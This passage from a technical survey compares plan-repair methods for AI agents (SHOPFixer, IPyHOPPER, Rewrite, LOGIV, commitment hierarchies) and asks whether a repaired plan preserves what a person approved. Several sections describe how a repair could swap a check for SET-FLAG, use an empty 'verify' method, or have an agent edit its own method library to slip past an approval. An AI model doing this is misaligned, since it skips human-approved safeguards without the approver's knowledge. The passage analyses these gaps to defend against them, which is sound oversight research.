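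Tewari checked the results with a separate program, which evaluated the basic model 1.6 million times and found no violations. It also confirmed the formula for spreading damage on 600 random graphs. These tests check the mathematics, but they involve no deployed agents and don't measure how approvers respond to changed plans. Tewari compares the model with published results, including those of Fox and colleagues, but fits no parameters to them, and whoever deploys the agent still has to choose σ.

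## Hierarchical task network repair: keeping the tree of subtasks

Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning uses a tree of tasks, much like PRIAR's, to record which actions are parts of the same job, such as SNAPSHOT and COMPARE. A stability distance doesn't capture this grouping because it treats a plan as a collection of actions. In HTN planning, a task that the agent can't execute directly as an action is abstract, and the planner splits it into subtasks using a rule called a method, which may have its own preconditions. The tree also records which method the planner chose for each abstract task.

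In the HTN systems below, an action can enter the plan only through a method, whereas PRIAR could add a new task whenever a condition was missing. Höller, Bercher and colleagues point out in *HTN Plan Repair via Model Transformation* that a hierarchy can guarantee properties that preconditions and effects don't express, such as that the agent performs certain actions only in combination.

### The database plan as a tree

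Suppose the top task is MIGRATE, which splits into SECURE-COPY ("secure a copy"), LOAD and RETIRE. SECURE-COPY splits into SNAPSHOT and COMPARE. Subtasks now have a fixed order, so COMPARE always comes before LOAD. The author of the library, the collection of available methods, may also have written alternatives:

| Method | Task | Subtasks | Needed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| main | MIGRATE | SECURE-COPY, LOAD, RETIRE | approved plan, repairs 1 to 3 |
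| copy-and-check | SECURE-COPY | SNAPSHOT, COMPARE | approved plan, repair 1 |
| backup-and-check | SECURE-COPY | FETCH-NIGHTLY, COMPARE | repair 2 |
| copy-and-flag | SECURE-COPY | SNAPSHOT, SET-FLAG | repair 3 |
| stream-and-force | MIGRATE | STREAM, FORCE-RETIRE | repair 4 |

The approved tree uses only *main* and *copy-and-check*. If the library contains no other methods, the planner can't produce repairs 2, 3 or 4, even though the agent can run SET-FLAG and a plan validator would accept the result. If the library contains all five methods, *copy-and-flag* is as legitimate as *copy-and-check* for securing a copy. The approved tree doesn't show the alternatives, so whoever approves it also relies on methods they may never have seen.

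In *HTN Replanning from the Middle*, Bansod, Patra and colleagues warn that replanning may fail or give poor plans unless someone has carefully written the methods to work in unexpected states. This is a good reason to write fallback methods, but each one also adds to what the agent may do under an existing approval.

### SHOPFixer: causal links across the tree

In *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning*, Goldman, Kuter and Freedman describe SHOPFixer, which repairs plans made by the HTN planner SHOP3. During planning, it adds causal links to the tree of subtasks. The consumer of a link can be an abstract task, because the method chosen for that task may have preconditions. If several earlier actions made the same fact true, the link starts at the latest one.

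SHOPFixer indexes the links by fact. When *snapshot* becomes false, it looks up the tasks that need *snapshot* and finds that COMPARE is the earliest. It then goes up to COMPARE's parent task, SECURE-COPY, and replans it from the current state. The accident and the steps that have already run stay fixed, since planning can't undo them. SECURE-COPY starts over, so *copy-and-check* gives a new SNAPSHOT followed by COMPARE, which is repair 1.

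If no method for SECURE-COPY works, SHOPFixer can go up to MIGRATE, where it may find *stream-and-force*. It searches by backjumping, which means skipping back over irrelevant decisions to an earlier one that is relevant to the failure.

The grouping helps when the snapshot disappears after COMPARE has run. LOAD is then the earliest task affected, and its parent is MIGRATE. Planning MIGRATE again with *main* restores all of SECURE-COPY, so the agent takes a new snapshot and checks it. An agent using a regression monitor would load the new snapshot without checking it, because *verified* is still true.

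This protection also depends on which methods the library contains. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* includes a satellite test domain whose library has a method that skips calibrating an instrument when it doesn't need calibration. A similar method that skipped COMPARE whenever *verified* was true would bring the problem back.

SHOPFixer sometimes repairs more than it has to. If a step needs either of two facts, only one of them gets a link, and losing that fact triggers a repair even when the other still holds. In Goldman and colleagues' version, repairing a task also discards the breakdown of later tasks under the same parent. If LOAD and RETIRE had commands below them, a repair of SECURE-COPY could change those commands too. An approval check would therefore have to cover the whole repaired tree, not just the part that broke.

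Goldman and colleagues tested stability on 70 problems from three domains, with ten random disturbances for each problem. They preferred normalized compression distance to action distance. Action distance ignores the order of steps and counts replacing one truck with another as just as large a change as replacing a truck with a boat. Compression distance compares the size of two plans compressed together with their sizes compressed separately, so it is smaller when the plans share more text.

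By this measure, SHOPFixer's repairs were closer to the original plans than new plans were, and repairing was substantially faster than replanning. The researchers extended LPG, the local-search planner that Fox and colleagues had used, to handle failures during execution. The extended LPG's repairs were also more stable than its new plans, but they clearly saved time in only one domain. In another, repair and replanning each took about 0.02 seconds on most problems.

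Compression distance has the same weakness as counting commands when used to judge whether an approval still covers a repaired plan. Replacing a short COMPARE with SET-FLAG changes very little of a long plan, so the measured distance is small.

### IPyHOPPER: finding damage by simulation

Zaidins, Roberts and Nau introduced IPyHOPPER in *Implicit Dependency Detection for HTN Plan Repair*. IPyHOPPER has no causal links. Its actions and methods are ordinary Python functions, without a separate list of preconditions and effects from which a program could work out the links.

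When COMPARE fails, IPyHOPPER removes everything below SECURE-COPY and looks for a method that works from the current state. It then simulates the rest of the plan. If a later action fails in the simulation, IPyHOPPER repairs the tree there and continues simulating. When no method works for a task, it tries the parent task, and so on up to the root. Later parts of the tree stay unchanged if they simulate without failure.

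IPyHOPPER's predecessor, IPyHOP, threw away everything after the failure. Keeping the later parts reduced mean processor time by 34% to 41% on the three domains from the SHOPFixer tests.

IPyHOPPER checks whether each action it keeps can run, but not whether the preconditions of the methods above it still hold. Suppose RETIRE sits below an abstract task whose method requires *owner-agrees*, but RETIRE itself does not. If the owner withdraws consent before that task begins, SHOPFixer finds the broken link, but IPyHOPPER's simulation succeeds and the agent retires the database. An approver may care a good deal about such a condition, which concerns whether the agent should take a step rather than whether it can.

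### Rewrite: making the whole history fit

Höller and colleagues' method has no name of its own, and *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* calls it Rewrite. It turns the broken plan into a new planning problem that an ordinary HTN planner can solve:

1. For each action that has run, Rewrite creates a copy with a numbered marker. The first copy needs marker 0 and replaces it with marker 1, the next replaces marker 1 with marker 2, and so on.
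2. The last copy also has the accident as an effect. For the database, the copy of SNAPSHOT leaves *snapshot* false.
3. All the original actions, and the goal, require the final marker.
4. New methods let the planner use a copy wherever it could have used the original action.

Every solution must therefore begin with exactly the steps the agent has run. The whole sequence, including those steps, must also be a valid way to carry out the original tasks. Rewrite doesn't freeze any part of the tree or try to preserve the rest of the old plan. The planner may even use different methods to account for the completed steps.

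Höller and colleagues justify the strict treatment of history with the example of a car that must pay a toll for every road segment it uses in a city centre. The original plan is to use three segments and then pay three tolls. After the first segment, the next road turns out to be closed, and the detour takes three more segments. A planner that starts again from the car's current position plans only three payments, although the car will have used four segments. Rewrite includes the first segment in the new tree, and the method that accounts for it adds the fourth payment.

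The same rule makes Rewrite reject repair 1 of the database plan. The full sequence would be SNAPSHOT, SNAPSHOT, COMPARE, LOAD, RETIRE, and no method in the table puts two snapshots in a row. Rewrite rejects repairs 2, 3 and 4 for similar reasons. The author could allow a retry by adding a method that splits SECURE-COPY into SNAPSHOT and another SECURE-COPY. But if the library also contains *backup-and-check* and *copy-and-flag*, the new method would also allow repairs 2 and 3.

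Rewrite can also accept a bad repair that the other systems can't reach. Suppose the snapshot survives, but the checksums are gone and the disk has no room for another snapshot. The library has *copy-and-flag* but not *stream-and-force*. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER have to restart SECURE-COPY, and they fail because there is no room for another snapshot. Rewrite can reinterpret the completed SNAPSHOT as the first step of *copy-and-flag* and continue with SET-FLAG, LOAD and RETIRE. The agent then retires the old database without checking the copy. Being strict about what has already happened therefore doesn't ensure that a repair preserves what the person approved.

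Höller and colleagues also cite results showing that deciding whether a library can generate a given sequence of actions is NP-complete. Finding a repair in Rewrite's sense is undecidable in general, which means that no program can always determine whether one exists. An approval system should therefore ask the agent for the repaired tree as well as the steps. A program can then easily check the tree by comparing each split with the method the agent says it used.

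### How the three systems compare

*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* proves that IPyHOPPER can produce every repair SHOPFixer can, plus some that SHOPFixer rules out because it also checks the methods' preconditions. The Rewrite algorithm can produce some repairs that neither of the others can, but it can't produce some that both of them can. SHOPFixer can produce any repair that both Rewrite and IPyHOPPER can.

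Under the formal definition used in these proofs, a repair seems to replan only the unfinished subtasks of a half-completed task, which would rule out repair 1. But in the same work's examples, SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER restart the whole task.

For the experiments, the researchers gave all three systems the same plans and disturbances, with one disturbance per run and a limit of 300 seconds. The Satellite and Rovers domains involve collecting observations, and Openstacks involves scheduling production to fill orders. Since no working version of Rewrite was available, the researchers wrote one and ran it with SHOP3.

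| Domain | Runs | SHOPFixer | IPyHOPPER | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 60–85%, depending on the problem |
| Rovers | 1,000 | 97.3% | 92.5% | 90.2% |
| Openstacks | 1,500 | 100% | 97.0% | 100% |

Most of Rewrite's failures come from its definition of a repair. In Satellite it never ran out of time, and in 91 of its 98 Rovers failures it proved that the problem was unsolvable. One Satellite case is much like the lost snapshot. An instrument loses its calibration after the satellite has calibrated it and turned it towards a target. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER calibrate it again. Rewrite can't, because the library requires an observation after each calibration, so no valid plan has two calibrations without an observation between them.

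Openstacks shows how much a change in the domain model can matter. The researchers had added an action that resets an order, because many disturbances would otherwise have made the problem unsolvable. This action also helped Rewrite. Rewrite benefited too because preconditions, more than methods, determine which actions the planner can choose in that domain.

IPyHOPPER has the loosest definition of a repair but solved fewer problems than SHOPFixer, because its search did not always find a permitted repair in time. IPyHOPPER uses chronological backtracking, which undoes the most recent decision first, whether or not it contributed to the failure. On one large Rovers problem it succeeded in 36% of runs, compared with 100% for SHOPFixer. All its Openstacks failures were timeouts.

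On easier problems, IPyHOPPER was generally the fastest because it doesn't maintain causal links. SHOPFixer scaled better to larger problems, and its run times varied less. Rewrite was usually the slowest because it replans from the beginning, including the steps that have already run. The researchers caution that Rewrite's designers had not yet tried to make it efficient.

In an earlier paper, *A Comparative Analysis of Plan Repair in HTN Planning*, some of the same researchers (Goldman, Zaidins and colleagues) recommend Rewrite's definition when the library captures which sequences of actions are correct, and the looser one when the exact sequence matters less. In their example, a traveller takes a bus to the train station, finds it closed, and takes another bus to the airport. Rewrite rejects this trip because no method includes both buses, although most people who had approved the journey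 would presumably prefer the extra bus to being stranded.

### What makes it the same node?

After any of repairs 1 to 3, the tree still has a node called SECURE-COPY. A program that protects the approved tree needs a rule for deciding whether this is still the node the person approved. The rule could require the repair to keep the node's name, its subtasks or its effects.

| What the repair must keep | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repair 4 |
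|---|---|---|---|---|
| name (SECURE-COPY) | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| subtasks (SNAPSHOT, COMPARE) | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| effects (*snapshot*, *verified*) | passes | passes | passes | fails |

Keeping a task in the tree does not guarantee that the agent will do it. Zaidins and colleagues tested IPyHOPPER on a domain in which an underwater robot completes a competition course with some optional tasks. If no other method works for an optional task, the planner can use a method that decomposes it into no actions. The task's node then stays in the tree even though the robot does no work for it. An empty method for a "verify" task would let a database agent skip the check in the same way.

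Keeping the effects gives the same results here, because SET-FLAG has the same effect as COMPARE, but it requires more computation. In Höller and colleagues' formalism, only actions have effects, so a program would have to work out what SECURE-COPY achieves from the actions below it.

Of these rules, only keeping the subtasks stops repair 3. Like ABTWEAK's definition, it also sends harmless substitutes back to the person. But a tree lets the person vary the strictness from node to node. For example, they could require SNAPSHOT and COMPARE below SECURE-COPY but let the agent choose the commands below LOAD.

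A program could also limit how far up the tree a repair may go. If the agent may change only what is below SECURE-COPY, repair 4 goes back to the person, because it replaces the way MIGRATE is split. Repair 3 still passes if *copy-and-flag* is in the library. To prevent that, the program could show the person every method available for the approved nodes and let them strike out the ones they don't want. For SECURE-COPY that means reading three short lines, but a large library could have too many methods to review.

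The library must then stay fixed. Lin and Bercher (2021), in *On the Computational Complexity of Correcting HTN Domain Models*, study systems that change their planning model at a user's request so that a plan the model had ruled out becomes a solution. Deciding whether suitable changes exist is NP-complete in general, but a particular case can be easy, so the complexity is not a safeguard. An agent that could edit its own library could add *copy-and-flag* after the disk fails and then present repair 3 as an ordinary way to secure a copy. The approval should therefore specify both the tree and the library version.

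### Revising an accepted itinerary

In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested IPyHOPPER on a task closer to repairing an approved plan, in which an agent revises a travel itinerary that has already been accepted. In 500 cases, a single flight, hotel or attraction became unavailable. A valid revision existed in 375 of them. In the other 125, the traveller required the hotel that was no longer available, so the correct response was to report that the request was impossible. Another 200 cases, all solvable, had two or three disruptions at once.

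The researchers compared three approaches:

- **Replanning:** a language model extracts the traveller's requirements, and a constraint solver called Z3 builds a new itinerary with no preference for the old one.
- **Hierarchical repair:** IPyHOPPER reconstructs a task tree from the accepted itinerary and repairs it without a language model.
- **Local editing:** a language model adds, replaces or deletes items, using a procedure adapted from the iTIMO benchmark.

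The table gives the results with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the language model. The share of the itinerary kept covers successful revisions only.

| Approach | Success, one disruption | Itinerary kept | Success, several disruptions | Itinerary kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning | 97.0% | 65% | 93.0% | 57% |
| Hierarchical repair | 96.8% | 93% | 89.0% | 87% |
| Local editing | 87.8% | 93% | 67.0% | 86% |

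With one disruption, replanning and hierarchical repair were almost equally successful, but replanning made an average of 6.6 changes and hierarchical repair made one. The averages were 6.8 and 1 on the 346 cases that both solved, so the gap isn't due to their solving different cases.

With several disruptions, replanning succeeded more often. IPyHOPPER typically took about two seconds but reached the 300-second limit in 12 of the 200 cases. Local editing made few changes to the plan. With one disruption, it used about 23,500 language model tokens per case, compared with about 1,400 for replanning.

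Yuan and colleagues conclude that no strategy is best on every measure. They caution that the systems differed in more than their general approach, for example in how many options they could try. Success rates also depended on the language model. With one disruption, they ranged from 84.6% to 97.0% for replanning and from 67.0% to 88.6% for local editing.

The impossible cases matter for approval because they require the agent to go back to the traveller. IPyHOPPER and replanning with Gemini both recognized all 125, but local editing with another model, Qwen 3.8 Flash, recognized only 48%. The test covers only one kind of conflict, a required hotel that is no longer available.

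The study measures how much of an accepted itinerary survives, but not whether travellers would still accept the repaired version. A replacement hotel counts as one change whether it is next door or in a part of town the traveller wanted to avoid. The trips also hadn't started, so the systems never had to fit a repair around steps already taken, which is where Rewrite differs most from SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER.

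## LOGIV: a robot system that derives its repair goal from the steps it keeps

A hierarchical planner can repair a plan only with the methods in its library. *LOGIV* (Lu, Xie and colleagues, October 2026), a system designed to help robots recover from disturbances during long tasks, has no such library. It chooses which of the remaining steps to keep, calculates what must be true for them to work, and plans new steps to make it true. Nobody approves the plan in this setting, but in the database example, the same calculation would protect four of the seven approved links without a list of links to protect.

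The running example is a robot that builds a bridge by placing supports and laying a beam across them. If something moves a support before the beam arrives, LOGIV restores the support and keeps the steps for the beam. LOGIV handles only the high-level plan. A separate neural network, the execution policy, turns each step into arm movements.

### Building links from a finished plan

LOGIV starts from a fixed description of the actions, objects, initial state and goal, written in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems. An ordinary planner finds a sequence of steps, and VAL simulates it. If VAL rejects the sequence, LOGIV excludes it and the planner searches again.

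A compiler then turns the valid plan into a graph. For each precondition, it searches backward for the nearest earlier step that makes the condition true and draws a causal edge from that step to the one that needs the condition. START supplies the initial facts, as in plan-space planning, and a GOAL node replaces FINISH. For the sequence SNAPSHOT, COMPARE, LOAD, RETIRE, this produces exactly the seven approved links. An agent whose language model writes only a list of steps could get its links the same way if it has reliable action descriptions.

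The graph also has resource edges, which keep two steps in order when both need the same arm or gripper, or when one undoes a condition that the other needs or produces. In the database plan, RETIRE deletes *old-online*, which SNAPSHOT needs, so a resource edge keeps SNAPSHOT before RETIRE. *Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning* (2026), a comparison of ways to loosen the order of a plan, uses more specific labels, which record whether an ordering supplies a condition or protects a link from a threat. A program could use such labels to tell an approver why two steps can't be swapped.

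Choosing the nearest producer is a convention. *Computational Aspects of Reordering Plans* describes an older algorithm, KK, that also builds one link per precondition but chooses the earliest producer whose effect no later step undoes. The choice matters if a repair keeps COMPARE in the plan and adds SET-FLAG right after it. SET-FLAG becomes the nearest producer of *verified*, but COMPARE is still the earliest, so a program using KK's links would report that the approved link to RETIRE was intact. The nearest producer is therefore safer for checking an approval.

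A condition about a quantity can need more than one producer. Scala and Torasso (2015), in *Deordering and Numeric Macro Actions for Plan Repair*, give the example of a plane that needs more fuel to take off than any single refuelling provides. The condition then depends on a set of steps, and their method searches for a small set that is sufficient. LOGIV's conditions are only true or false, so the problem doesn't arise, but it would if a person approved retiring the database only after three separate checks had passed.

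The compiler also relies on VAL checking the plan correctly. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found faulty plans that VAL accepted. They wrote another validator, proved it correct with a theorem prover, and report that its speed is competitive with VAL's. Their validator supports actions with typed objects and logical preconditions, so it could probably check plans like LOGIV's.

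### Finished steps whose effects have gone

LOGIV records whether a step has finished separately from whether its effects still hold. Before each step, a vision-language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) reads the relevant facts from camera images, and LOGIV combines them with feedback from the robot. If a fact is unclear, the robot can look again up to three times, and LOGIV stops if the fact is still unclear. Once the facts are clear, LOGIV checks the step's preconditions and the edges leading to the step.

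After the step, LOGIV checks for the expected effects and marks the step as finished. It then checks every condition that START and the finished steps supply to the rest of the plan. Suppose the robot displaces a support while grasping the beam. Both the grasp and the earlier placement count as finished, but the support is no longer in position, so LOGIV begins a repair.

In the database example, SNAPSHOT stays finished after the disk failure, although COMPARE and LOAD have lost the condition it supplied. PRIAR would run the same SNAPSHOT node again, whereas LOGIV would add a second SNAPSHOT as a new node. A program comparing LOGIV's repair with the approved plan would therefore have to match steps by name. Like Reece and Tate's monitor, LOGIV checks only the condition, not its source.

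### Working backward through the steps it keeps

At the start of a repair, LOGIV replaces a step only if that step has just run and failed to produce its effects. If a later step lacks a precondition, or the effect of a finished step has disappeared, LOGIV keeps all the remaining steps and tries to restore the missing condition. After the disk failure, it therefore keeps COMPARE, LOAD and RETIRE.

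It then regresses the goal through the kept steps, from last to first.

| Step | Removed | Put in | Conditions required before the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETIRE | *retired* | *verified*, *loaded* | *verified*, *loaded* |
| LOAD | *loaded* | *snapshot* | *verified*, *snapshot* |
| COMPARE | *verified* | *snapshot* | *snapshot* |

The repair goal is *snapshot* alone. A regression monitor uses the same calculation to find where the agent can continue in an existing plan, but LOGIV gives the result to its planner as a new goal. The planner searches for a fragment, a sequence of steps that reaches this goal from the current state. LOGIV puts the fragment before the kept steps, and VAL simulates the combined plan.

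SNAPSHOT and FETCH-NIGHTLY each reach the repair goal in one step, so LOGIV could return repair 1 or repair 2. Repair 3 omits COMPARE and repair 4 omits all three kept steps, so LOGIV cannot return either one while it keeps those steps.

### Why some links survive

The four links that start at a kept step (links 4 to 7) survive because the fragment comes first. Link 4, for example, runs from COMPARE to RETIRE. The new steps all come before COMPARE, so the only step between COMPARE and RETIRE is LOAD, as in the approved plan. LOAD neither supplies *verified* nor deletes it, so the compiler again finds COMPARE as the nearest producer. The same holds for any link between two kept steps or a kept step and the goal.

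This holds even if the planner puts an unnecessary SET-FLAG in the fragment, because COMPARE still runs later and becomes the nearest producer. KK would choose SET-FLAG instead and report a broken link. This reasoning relies on the agent following the plan's order. LOGIV normally does, but if the next step isn't ready, it can run a later step that doesn't depend on it.

LOGIV does not protect the source of the lost condition in this way. The repair goal requires a snapshot without specifying where it comes from, so the planner can use FETCH-NIGHTLY as readily as SNAPSHOT. If the snapshot disappears after COMPARE has finished, the repair goal is *verified* and *snapshot*. *Verified* is still true, so LOGIV could load an unchecked copy, just as a regression monitor could.

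Howey and colleagues extended VAL to help people plan operations for Beagle 2, a Mars lander, and gave it a rule for choosing a producer. If the plan already contained an action that could supply the missing condition, or if only one available action could supply it, the program made the repair itself. Otherwise it reported the options to the person. For the lost snapshot, this rule would favour SNAPSHOT, which is in the approved plan. But if there were no room for a new snapshot, FETCH-NIGHTLY would be the only option left, and the program would use it without asking. To respect the approval, the planner could instead build the fragment only from approved steps and details the person did not see, such as UNLOCK, and the agent could go back to the person if that failed.

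### When the check itself fails

Suppose nothing has happened to the snapshot, but COMPARE runs and doesn't produce its effect, *verified*, perhaps because the copy is damaged. LOGIV therefore replaces COMPARE and keeps only LOAD and RETIRE. The repair goal is *verified* and *snapshot*. *Snapshot* is already true, and the planner can get *verified* by repeating COMPARE or by running SET-FLAG. Each takes one step, and VAL accepts both.

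LOGIV therefore protects the check when something goes wrong elsewhere in the plan, but not when the check itself fails, which is when the person most needs it. A program that enforces a person's approval should ask them again before LOGIV replaces an approved step with a different one, even on the first repair attempt.

### Widening the repair

If the planner finds no fragment or runs out of time, LOGIV expands the part of the plan it replaces to include the first kept step that the failure affects and every unfinished step that depends on it. It then calculates a new repair goal. If VAL finds a fault at a kept step, LOGIV replaces that step and its dependents. If the fault is inside the fragment, the planner tries again with the same steps kept.

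Suppose the disk failure leaves no room for a new snapshot and last night's backup is gone too. LOGIV would go through three rounds:

| Round | Steps kept | Repair goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | COMPARE, LOAD, RETIRE | *snapshot* | no fragment |
| 2 | LOAD | *snapshot*, *retired* | no fragment |
| 3 | none | *loaded*, *retired* | repair 4, among others |

The experiments allowed three rounds of repair per failure, so LOGIV could reach repair 4 just within the limit. When LOGIV keeps no steps, the repair goal is the original goal, and the check on the copy provides no protection.

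The repair goal in round 2 requires the new steps to retire the old database before LOAD runs, which can produce strange plans. Suppose the snapshot survives but COMPARE can't run because the stored checksums are gone. LOGIV again replaces COMPARE and RETIRE and keeps LOAD. The planner could then choose LOAD and FORCE-RETIRE as the new steps, and the kept LOAD would load the data a second time. VAL would accept this plan even though it retires the old database without a check.

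Putting the fragment first can also make LOGIV miss a repair. Suppose the new database has to be locked at the end, so the plan runs UNLOCK before LOAD and finishes with LOCK. Before UNLOCK runs, the password for LOCK expires and the agent can't renew it. LOGIV replaces LOCK and works backward from the goal *locked* until it reaches UNLOCK, which deletes that condition. It then stops without widening the repair, even if another locking command would work at the end. This failure is at least safe for an approval, because the agent can ask the person what to do.

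Older systems also widened repairs gradually. In *Plan Repair as an Extension of Planning*, van der Krogt and de Weerdt describe GPG, which splits a broken plan into a beginning that the agent can still run, an end that can still reach the goal, and a gap between them. GPG replans the gap and enlarges it after each failure, until it has discarded the whole plan. In *Efficient Plan Adaptation through Replanning Windows and Heuristic Goals*, Gerevini and Serina (2010) replan within limited windows of the plan, each with its own intermediate goals. LOGIV follows dependencies to choose which steps to replace, so those steps need not be next to each other in the plan.

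In their own method, van der Krogt and de Weerdt try removing different groups of dependent steps and estimate how much work it would take to complete the remaining plan. On average, their method took less than half as long as GPG on four of five sets of test problems and about twice as long on the other. The repaired plans were slightly longer than new ones. In one case, a robot has to take a ball to room C instead of room B, but under the repaired plan it still takes the ball to B first because adding steps at the end is easier than removing old ones. They suggest that users might accept a repaired plan more readily because it resembles the original, but they didn't test this.

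Once VAL accepts a repair, LOGIV builds a new graph from the current state. Finished steps stay finished, but the new START node supplies any of their effects that still hold. The new graph would therefore show START as the source of *verified* whether COMPARE or SET-FLAG had run before the repair. An approval check needs a separate record of which steps have run and what each one supplied.

### Experiments with simulated and real robots

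Lu and colleagues tested LOGIV on 20 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, ten each from the RoboTwin V2 and BiCoord benchmarks. They ran every task from ten starting positions, once without a disturbance and once with one. In one task, the disturbance moved a pot 10–15 cm sideways after the robot had picked up a can. They used three execution policies, π0.5, AHA-WAM and Light-WAM, each fine-tuned on the tasks.

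The researchers compared LOGIV with each policy alone and with their own adaptations of three recovery methods. VeriGraph-PDDL replans the rest of the task when a constraint fails. LERa-PDDL does the same after analysing the failure from images. VLM-RP-BT adds recovery actions to a behaviour tree, a structure that controls which action a robot tries next. The table shows success rates averaged over the three policies.

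| Method | RoboTwin V2, undisturbed | RoboTwin V2, disturbed | BiCoord, undisturbed | BiCoord, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 72% | 50% | 42% | 38% |
| VeriGraph-PDDL | 78% | 67% | 53% | 44% |
| LERa-PDDL | 77% | 68% | 50% | 45% |
| VLM-RP-BT | 77% | 69% | 53% | 45% |
| LOGIV | 82% | 72% | 58% | 50% |

LOGIV had the highest success rate with every policy on both benchmarks. It also restored the disturbed condition in 68–85% of recoverable cases, compared with 56–82% for the other recovery methods. But when runs were disturbed, it beat the best alternative by only two to five successes per hundred runs, and most of the improvement over the policy alone came from having any recovery method. For approved plans, the steps LOGIV keeps are therefore a stronger reason to prefer it than its success rate.

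The researchers also removed parts of LOGIV one at a time, using π0.5 on the RoboTwin tasks.

| Version | Success with disturbances | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Full LOGIV | 60% | |
| No check of dependencies between steps | 48% | |
| Steps to replace chosen by position in the plan | 52% | undisturbed success fell from 72% to 61% |
| All remaining steps replanned | 54% | repeated steps rose from 0.2 to 1.6 |
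| Repaired plan not validated | 57% | restored conditions fell from 72% to 62% |

Checking dependencies made the largest difference. Choosing which steps to change by their position altered the same share of the remaining plan as LOGIV, 24.6% on average, but succeeded less often. This shows that it matters which steps a repair changes, as well as how many. The repeated steps are those that had already been completed and whose effects still held.

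The effect of removing validation is harder to explain. If the regression is correct and the fragment reaches the repair goal, the combined plan should always be valid. Either the regression was sometimes wrong, the fragment sometimes failed to reach the goal, or some of the difference is due to chance.

Lu and colleagues tested π0.5 with and without LOGIV on real robots, giving each version ten trials on each of three tasks, without deliberate disturbances. With LOGIV, successes rose from 7 to 9 for putting a tomato in a bowl, from 3 to 5 for building with blocks, and from 2 to 3 for plugging in a network cable. The total rose from 12 of 30 to 17 of 30, which they treat as a trend because there were so few trials. In most of the remaining cable failures, the robot lined up the plug but couldn't push it in, which a better plan wouldn't fix.

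### Limits of a valid repair

LOGIV may not find the smallest repair, because its planner stops at the first fragment it finds. It may also fail to find a repair when one exists, because each planning call is limited to 30 seconds.

A repair that VAL accepts can also fail if the state or action model given to VAL is wrong. For example, GPT-4o may wrongly label a support as in place. The action model stayed fixed throughout the experiments, so LOGIV couldn't add actions of its own.

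LOGIV's design allows for human assistance, but Lu and colleagues turned it off in every experiment. They intend it to help with recovery, not to let a person approve changes to the plan. When a fact stayed unclear or LOGIV reached a limit, the trial ended. Lu and colleagues counted these trials together with other failures, so the success rates don't show how often an agent would have had to ask a person.

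## Rule or model judgement: deciding which results survive a change

If the snapshot disappears after COMPARE has run, LOGIV may load a copy that nobody has checked, because *verified* is still true. A fixed rule could decide whether the finished comparison still counts, or the agent could ask a language model. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) compares these two approaches for a related problem, in which a user changes a request while an agent is working on it. The aim in that problem is to avoid repeating costly tool calls, and nobody approves the plan.

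In one example, an agent looking for a hotel has run a search, filtered the results by location and then filtered them by rating. If the user also asks for reviews, all three sets of results remain valid. But if the user wants to be near the airport instead, the location results are out of date, and so are the rating results, because they came from the old list of hotels. A model that considers the rating results alone may keep them, since the user said nothing about ratings.

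### Keep, patch or discard

Chowdhury represents the plan as a graph in which each node records a subgoal, the result the agent obtained and its cost. Edges join the nodes that produce results to the nodes that use them, much as causal links do. The agent also records which of the user's requirements each node used. A node depends on a requirement if it used that requirement directly or if one of its producers depends on that requirement.

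After a change, each finished node gets one of three labels. "Keep" means the agent reuses the result unchanged. "Patch" means it makes a correction that takes little work, such as changing the format, and "discard" means it throws the result away. A node gets "keep" only if it depends on nothing that changed and all its producers are also labelled "keep".

The study compares three ways of involving a language model:

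- **Per-node:** the model labels each node separately.
- **Informed:** the model still labels each node separately, but it also learns whether the node's direct producers survived.
- **Structured:** the model reads the user's message once and identifies what changed. A fixed procedure then works through the graph from producers to consumers and labels every node.

An exact planner then finds the cheapest way to finish the task with the surviving results.

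Chowdhury adapts five requirements for this process from belief revision, a branch of logic that studies how to change beliefs when new information arrives. The two that matter most here are that the agent must reuse only results that are valid under the new request, and that the new plan must be the cheapest one that satisfies it.

### Why one node isn't enough

No deterministic rule that considers one node at a time can meet both requirements in every case. Chowdhury proves this with a pair of two-step plans, which SNAPSHOT and COMPARE can illustrate. Suppose both steps have run, and the person then changes the cutoff date for the records to be moved. COMPARE's own instructions don't mention the cutoff.

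In the first plan, SNAPSHOT copies every record regardless of the cutoff, so the copy and the comparison both remain valid when the cutoff changes. In the second, SNAPSHOT copies only the records up to the cutoff, so the change makes the copy wrong and the comparison out of date.

A rule based only on COMPARE gets the same input in both cases, COMPARE's instructions and the fact that they haven't changed, so it must give COMPARE the same label in both. Labelling it "keep" reuses an out-of-date result in the second plan, while "patch" or "discard" wastes work in the first. Choosing the label at random doesn't help, because a rule that never reuses an out-of-date result can never choose "keep" in the second plan, and therefore can never choose it in the first.

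Knowing whether the direct producers survived is enough, because their labels already reflect everything those producers depend on. The structured method also meets all five requirements, as long as the model correctly identifies what changed and the agent has recorded every dependency.

The proof applies to any model that judges nodes without this information, however capable the model is. It does not cover a model that receives the whole graph and labels all the nodes together, and none of the three designs tests such a model.

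### Results in three environments

The first environment, CostBench, involves travel planning. Chowdhury made 1,080 test cases by applying three kinds of change to 120 requests at an early, middle or late point. In the table, 0% savings means the agent spent as much as it would have by starting again, and 100% means it saved as much as possible.

| Method | Correct | Savings | Out-of-date results reused |
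|---|---|---|---|
| Start again | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Finish the old task | 0% | – | – |
| Keep every result | 67% | – | 360 |
| Fixed rule, told what changed | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Per-node, GPT-4o | 100% | 44% | 0 |
| Structured, GPT-4o, paraphrased requests | 100% | 90% | 0 |

The fixed rule reduced the average cost by 43%, from 119.15 to 67.95. With requests written from a template, the structured method also achieved all the possible savings. With paraphrased requests, every mistake involved the phrase "that's more than I need". GPT-4o took this as a change of preferences, so the agent discarded results it could have kept.

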